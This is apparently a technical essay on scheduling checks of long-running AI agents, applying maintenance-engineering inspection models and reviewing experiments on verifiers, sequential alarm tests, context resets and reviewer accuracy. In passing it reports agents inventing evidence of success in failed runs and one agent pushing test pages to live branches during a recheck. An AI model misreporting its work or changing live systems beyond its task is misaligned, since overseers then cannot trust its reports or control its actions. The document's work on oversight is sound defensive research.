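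The work also needs a check before delivery, because mistakes in finishing it take effect very quickly. An agent that wrongly declares a task complete may deliver it at the next step. The agent's own report is also least reliable when the run has failed. Zhao and colleagues found invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these inventions began at or after the point of no observed recovery. The final check should therefore test the work against the original requirements, without relying on the agent's summary.

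How much checking should move from the middle of a run to these late points depends on how often agents take actions they cannot undo. The failure collections provide little evidence on this. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so nearly every error could still have been corrected before delivery. Errors take effect sooner when agents send messages, make payments or change live databases, so a schedule based on these runs would check those agents too late.

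## Alternatives to a fixed schedule of denser late checks

A schedule fixed in advance uses only the step number, so it treats all runs that have reached step 200 alike. An operator can instead choose when to check next based on a run's observed condition, or remove whatever makes errors more frequent, for example by giving the agent a fresh context. Maintenance engineers do both, and their models help estimate the benefit of each.

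### Inspection guided by condition

Many inspections show how worn a machine is as well as whether it has failed. *Maintenance Policies When Deterioration Can be Observed by Inspections* (Luss, 1976) models a machine that passes through a series of states and stays in each for a random time. The aim was to find the schedule of inspections and preventive repairs with the lowest expected cost per unit of time.

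Under the rule that models of this kind produce, the operator replaces the machine if its observed state is at or beyond a fixed limit. *Marginal Checking of a Markovian Degradation Unit* (1976) calls this a control limit rule. If the state is better than the limit, the operator uses the state to choose when to inspect next. Mine and Kawai (1982), in *An Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Policy of a Deteriorating System*, found that the best interval gets shorter as the system degrades. These decisions don't depend on the machine's age, because in these models the machine's future depends only on its current state.

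Suppose an agent starts a task understanding it correctly and makes no serious errors as long as it does. At each step it has a 1% chance of becoming confused, for example by losing track of a requirement. Once confused, it has a 5% chance per step of making a silent error. A check reveals both confusion and errors. One check and one step taken after an undetected error count as equal losses. For simplicity, the operator does not correct the confusion.

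The hazard in this example, judged by step number alone, rises from zero towards 1% and then levels off. But two runs free of errors at step 100 can need very different intervals before the next check. It should come 23 steps later if the check at step 100 finds that the agent still understands the task, but 6 steps later if the agent is confused.

| Schedule | Expected loss, in steps |
|---|---|
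| Best even spacing | 16.0 |
| Best schedule based on step number | 15.6 |
| 23 steps if the agent is not confused, 6 if it is | 12.5 |

Adapting the schedule to the step number reduces the loss by about 2%, and adapting it to the observed state reduces it by 22%. The larger reduction depends on checks that can detect the agent's confusion before it causes an error. A test suite usually can't do this, but a reviewer who asks the agent to restate the requirements might.

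### Warning signs during a run

An operator can also react to signs that appear between checks. *Warnings of Malfunction* compares maintenance at fixed intervals with maintenance on demand, which responds to signals from the production process. An agent's harness already records failed commands, repeated actions and outputs that it can't parse as valid actions. Another model can also score each step. A simple rule might trigger a full check when the same command has failed twice, when three of the last ten actions have failed, or when the scores fall below a threshold.

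Visible signs of trouble are a poor trigger for a check, because they were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones in the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated. The agent's response was more informative. Their combined figures imply that about 6% of successful runs and 45% of failed runs contained signs that the agent did not respond to in time. Seeing this in a run would raise its estimated risk of failure from 20% to about 66%. However, the annotators had the complete record, while a harness would have to decide within a few steps whether the agent had responded.

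Reacting to every mistake would also lead to many unnecessary checks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 local errors, of which one per run was critical. Agents later repaired 62% of the remaining errors, and 31% persisted until the end. Unless the agent's next action is irreversible, a check could wait a few steps to give the agent time to repair the error itself.

Some errors, such as the wrong file-format rule in the gotree example, produce no signs. Without scheduled checks, they could remain hidden until delivery, so triggered checks have to supplement a basic schedule.

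### A sequential test with a limit on false alarms

Monitoring scores after every step raises the chance of a false alarm during a run. If a successful run has a 5% chance of an alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm in 20 steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The test works with scores from any verifier, a model that rates the agent's steps.

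1. The operator collects past runs with their scores and final outcomes, and divides them into two sets.
2. On the first set, the operator trains a simple classifier for each step. It estimates the chance g that a run will succeed, given all its scores up to that step.
3. The operator converts this estimate into a ratio, M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the overall success rate. M says how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one.
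4. On the second set, the operator takes only the successful runs and notes the highest M that each one reached. The alarm threshold is high enough that few successful runs ever exceed it.
5. During a new run, the harness updates M after each step and raises an alarm the first time M exceeds the threshold.

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The limit holds however often the harness checks the run because the fourth step uses the highest M from each run.

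Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from the second set because the classifiers only estimate the ratio. With their settings, a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 49 successful runs in that set. In their experiments, a few hundred past runs were enough for good results. If the operator knew the exact ratio, a threshold of 10 would give the same limit without the second set. The exact ratio averages 1 among successful runs, so at any given step it can exceed 10 in at most a tenth of them, and Ville's inequality extends this limit to the whole run.

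The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Method | Failing runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Raw scores, threshold set from successful runs | 36% | 12% |
| Raw scores, threshold of 0.4 | 84% | 60% |

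The method also stopped failing runs earlier. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a limit of 30%, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

However, stopping runs at an alarm saved little. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues kept 86% of the original accuracy with 84% of the tokens, while skipping 16% of the problems at random would keep about 84% of the accuracy with the same number of tokens. The gain was clearer in the best result on any dataset, which kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

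An alarm is more useful if it leads to a check, because a false alarm then wastes one check instead of a good run. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often runs fail. At the HotpotQA rates, 72% of alarms would be correct if half of all runs failed, but only 22% if a tenth did. Even a correct alarm predicts only that the run will fail, so the check finds nothing if the agent hasn't made its error yet.

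The method is promising but untested for long agent runs. Sadhuka and colleagues applied it to mathematics and question answering, where runs are short. Each step needs its own classifier, so the classifiers for the latest steps of long runs would have the least data. The verifier also has to score every step, which adds frequent, lightweight checks to the full ones. If the method works, its advantage over any fixed schedule is that the operator doesn't have to know in advance how the hazard changes, because alarms become more common late in a run only when the scores get worse there.

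### Experiments on when to check

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared checks every five steps with checks only when the agent declared the task complete. After an unfavourable verdict, the agent received feedback and could continue. The paper also tested two ways of checking. In direct judgement, the verifier evaluated the run without a preliminary step. In the two-step method, it described how people usually complete such a task before it saw what the agent had done, then evaluated the run. The tasks came from OSWorld, which uses desktop applications, and VisualWebArena, which uses websites.

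| Verifier and timing | Success on OSWorld | Success on VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Direct judgement, at completion | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Direct judgement, every 5 steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Two-step method, at completion | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Two-step method, every 5 steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

More frequent checks raised success by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points but used more verifier calls. On VisualWebArena, the better method of checking gained about 8 points at either frequency. Andrade and colleagues suggest that frequent checks on OSWorld keep agents out of states that are hard to recover from. But results were mixed across applications. With the two-step method, checking every five steps instead of at completion raised success in the email program from 36% to 47% and lowered it in the presentation program from 35% to 29%.

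*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compared 17 designs on seven coding models, using about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Some designs prompted the agent to test its work, either after each edit or on every third turn after its first edit. Others prompted it to recheck when it tried to finish, and one variant also did so once 80% of the time limit had passed. In the remaining designs, a separate model reviewed the finished work and returned its findings for repair.

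| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder every third turn | +3.8 points | +3.1 points |
| Reminder after each edit | +3.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Recheck at completion | +4.1 points | −0.3 points |
| Recheck at completion or at 80% of the time limit | +4.8 points | +4.1 points |
| Separate reviewer (range of four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |

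Reminders tied to edits did no better than reminders at regular intervals. Both kinds stopped after four reminders, so on a long run they all came near the start of the editing. The request at 80% of the time limit helped because it left time for repairs. In one run, a separate reviewer correctly found that a program did not clean up after cancelled tasks, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed it.

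The differences between the designs suggest that who checks the work matters at least as much as when they check it, but these differences are uncertain because one extra success moves a model's score by more than a point. A separate reviewer raised the total cost by 13 to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified.

Checks sometimes damaged the work. One agent had set up a web server correctly or almost correctly. When asked to recheck its work, it published test pages to the live branches, left them there, and failed the task. The inspection model does not include this kind of harm.

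None of these experiments compares checks that become denser late in a run with the same number of evenly spaced checks. Neither does *Cadence*, which used one interval throughout each setting. Such a comparison would need a very large sample. In the earlier 300-step example, where the hazard rises tenfold, the uneven schedule saves about one step per run, but the number of steps lost varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about 14. Detecting the saving four times out of five would take about 3,000 runs with each schedule.

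### Context resets as maintenance

Engineers describe a repair by how much of a machine's age it removes. Replacing the machine with a new one is a perfect renewal, because the hazard returns to its starting value. A minimal repair gets the machine working again but leaves its age unchanged. Kijima's virtual-age model covers the cases in between. The machine's hazard depends on a virtual age V, and each repair removes part of it:

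V after the repair = a × (V after the previous repair + time since then),

where a is between 0 for a perfect renewal and 1 for a minimal repair. In another version, the repair reduces only the age added since the previous repair.

A context reset is a repair of this kind if the growing record causes the hazard to rise. If the reset fully restores the original hazard, the intervals that were best after step 1 are best again. If it restores the hazard only partly, the schedule resumes from the point that matches the virtual age.

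Suppose again that the hazard rises linearly from 0.1% to 1% over 300 steps, and that the operator resets the context after steps 100 and 200. The table gives the hazard at the end of the run and the total loss from checks and undetected errors under the square-root rule, excluding the work of the resets.

| Effect of each reset | Hazard at step 300 | Interval at step 300 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
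| No effect | 1.0% | 14 steps | 30.4 steps |
| Halves the age added since the last reset | 0.7% | 17 steps | 26.3 steps |
| Halves the total age | 0.6% | 18 steps | 25.6 steps |
| Removes all age | 0.4% | 22 steps | 20.9 steps |

Two perfect resets save 9.5 steps, about nine times as much as matching the checks to the rising hazard. With these resets, the overhead of even spacing is only 21.2 steps, so the operator hardly needs an uneven schedule. The resets are worthwhile if each takes less than about 4.8 steps of work. A fresh agent may need more than that to read the files and find its place. Fewer resets would then be better.

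It is less clear whether resets lower an agent's hazard in practice. Qwen3-8B made fewer errors on the later steps of Zhao's chains when it received them as a new task, but Mittal's models did worse with a shortened record. Along with clutter, a reset removes information that the agent may still need.

### When the record is still useful

In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing part of the record at different points in a run. Their agents worked on planning tasks such as choosing courses or booking travel. At each chosen point, the researchers kept a block of failed attempts, replaced it with a summary, or deleted it. The agent then continued from the same state in all three versions.

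In one course-planning run, the block recorded six failed attempts to fill a place in the timetable. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five repetitions when the block was kept in full, but failed in all five when it was either summarized or deleted. From step 17 onwards, the agent succeeded with every version. At step 27, the same summary reduced prompt tokens in the rest of the run by 8%, while deleting the block made the rest of the run use 3.45 times as many tokens as keeping it.

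Always summarising the record lowered the success rate of all five models in the study, by between 3.6 and 14.8 points. For four of them, it also used more tokens in the runs that succeeded with or without summarising. A selective rule, which edited the record only when it predicted a benefit and little risk, kept the success rate within 1.6 points of that with the full record, but reduced token use only slightly. On Hunyuan-A13B, the rule edited 43% of the chosen points and cut prompt tokens by 2.1% without lowering success.

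The design probably favours the full record, because Chen and colleagues used only runs that had originally succeeded with it. They also edited a single block at a time, so the study does not show what a complete reset would do to a run with hundreds of steps. Their results still show that a fixed reset interval can be harmful, because a reset is safer after the agent has completed part of the task than while it is still searching for a solution, whatever the step number.

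### Checking what carries over

Resetting an agent's context does not repair errors already in the files, whereas replacing a worn machine removes any hidden failure. In the example with perfect resets, the hazard just before each reset is 0.4% and the interval between checks is about 22 steps. If the last check was 22 steps before the reset, the fresh agent inherits an undetected error about 8% of the time, and it lacks the record that might have helped it notice the error.

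A check should therefore come immediately before each reset. The operator has to verify the files and compare the summary with both the files and the original instructions. Pakhomov and colleagues edited agents' records and found that a false claim of success in a summary can do more harm than a visible mistake. If the check fails, the agent should usually repair the work before the reset, while it still has the details.

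### Reviewers and long records

Model-based reviewers often miss errors, even in short runs. Andrade and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of complete runs on OSWorld and VisualWebArena. The models recognised 34% to 78% of failures when judging directly, and 51% to 87% with the two-step method. They tended to accept flawed work and sometimes justified it.

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first error, or correctly found that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. This share was 70.4% on the question set with the shortest runs, which averaged about 4 steps, and 63.6% on the customer-service tasks, which averaged about 14. The model nevertheless labelled individual steps more accurately on the customer-service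 tasks. The two sets differ in much more than length, so the gap may have other causes. Fan and colleagues attribute a larger drop, in Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning, to task complexity. Its accuracy on the first error was 16.8 points lower on a harder set of research questions than on the set with the shortest runs, while its step accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

*TRAJDEBUG* reports that models found the critical step in failed runs less often as the runs got longer. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because picking one step out of 50 is harder than one out of 10. Longer records also contain more local errors that the model can mistake for the critical step.

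By contrast, models judging whether a whole run had failed recognised a larger share of failures in longer runs. On OSWorld, the models used by Andrade and colleagues recognised 41% of failures in runs of up to 10 steps and 89% in runs of more than 30. Andrade and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to the runs themselves. Only 2% of the longest runs succeeded, and many of the agents had gone so far wrong that their failures were obvious. The models also wrongly rejected a third of the few long runs that succeeded.

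Neither result isolates the effect of length on a reviewer. That would require planting the same error in records of different lengths, with equally good work around it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so an operator can't assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. The paper lists a preregistered test of run length as the next planned step. Until such results are available, operators can audit a random sample of late checks by hand.

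Measured detection rates can also be misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with four types of fault. These faults did not change the reply, so the model flagged the matching correct runs just as often, and its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi instructed the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct runs. The runs were simple, but comparing faulty runs with matching correct ones would be useful for testing any reviewer.

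### When late checks cost more

A reviewer who reads the whole record has twenty times as much to read at step 300 as at step 15. Under the square-root rule, this rising check cost offsets a rising hazard, and the best interval stays the same if both rise by the same factor. The table shows the best intervals when the hazard rises from 0.1% to 1%, with cost measured in steps taken after an undetected error.

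| Cost of a check, start to end | Interval at the start | Interval at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 45 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.5 to 2 | 32 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.2 to 2 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 to 2 | 14 steps | 20 steps |

If the cost of a check rises twentyfold, as in the last row, checks should become less frequent towards the end even though errors become more common.

If a check's chance of missing an error rises from 20% to 50% and misses are independent, the operator should make 41% more checks. If misses are not independent, a different reviewer or a better test would help more than another identical check.

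Operators can avoid much of the extra cost by limiting what the reviewer reads. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, giving reviewers the record of the run in addition to the task and the agent's changes raised the cost of the review by 29 to 43% and did not consistently improve the results. During a run, a reviewer could read only the requirements, the current files and the changes since the last passed check. The cost of reading would then depend mainly on the interval between checks. The reviewer might miss a conflict with an earlier decision that no longer appears in that material, so the check before delivery still has to cover the whole task.
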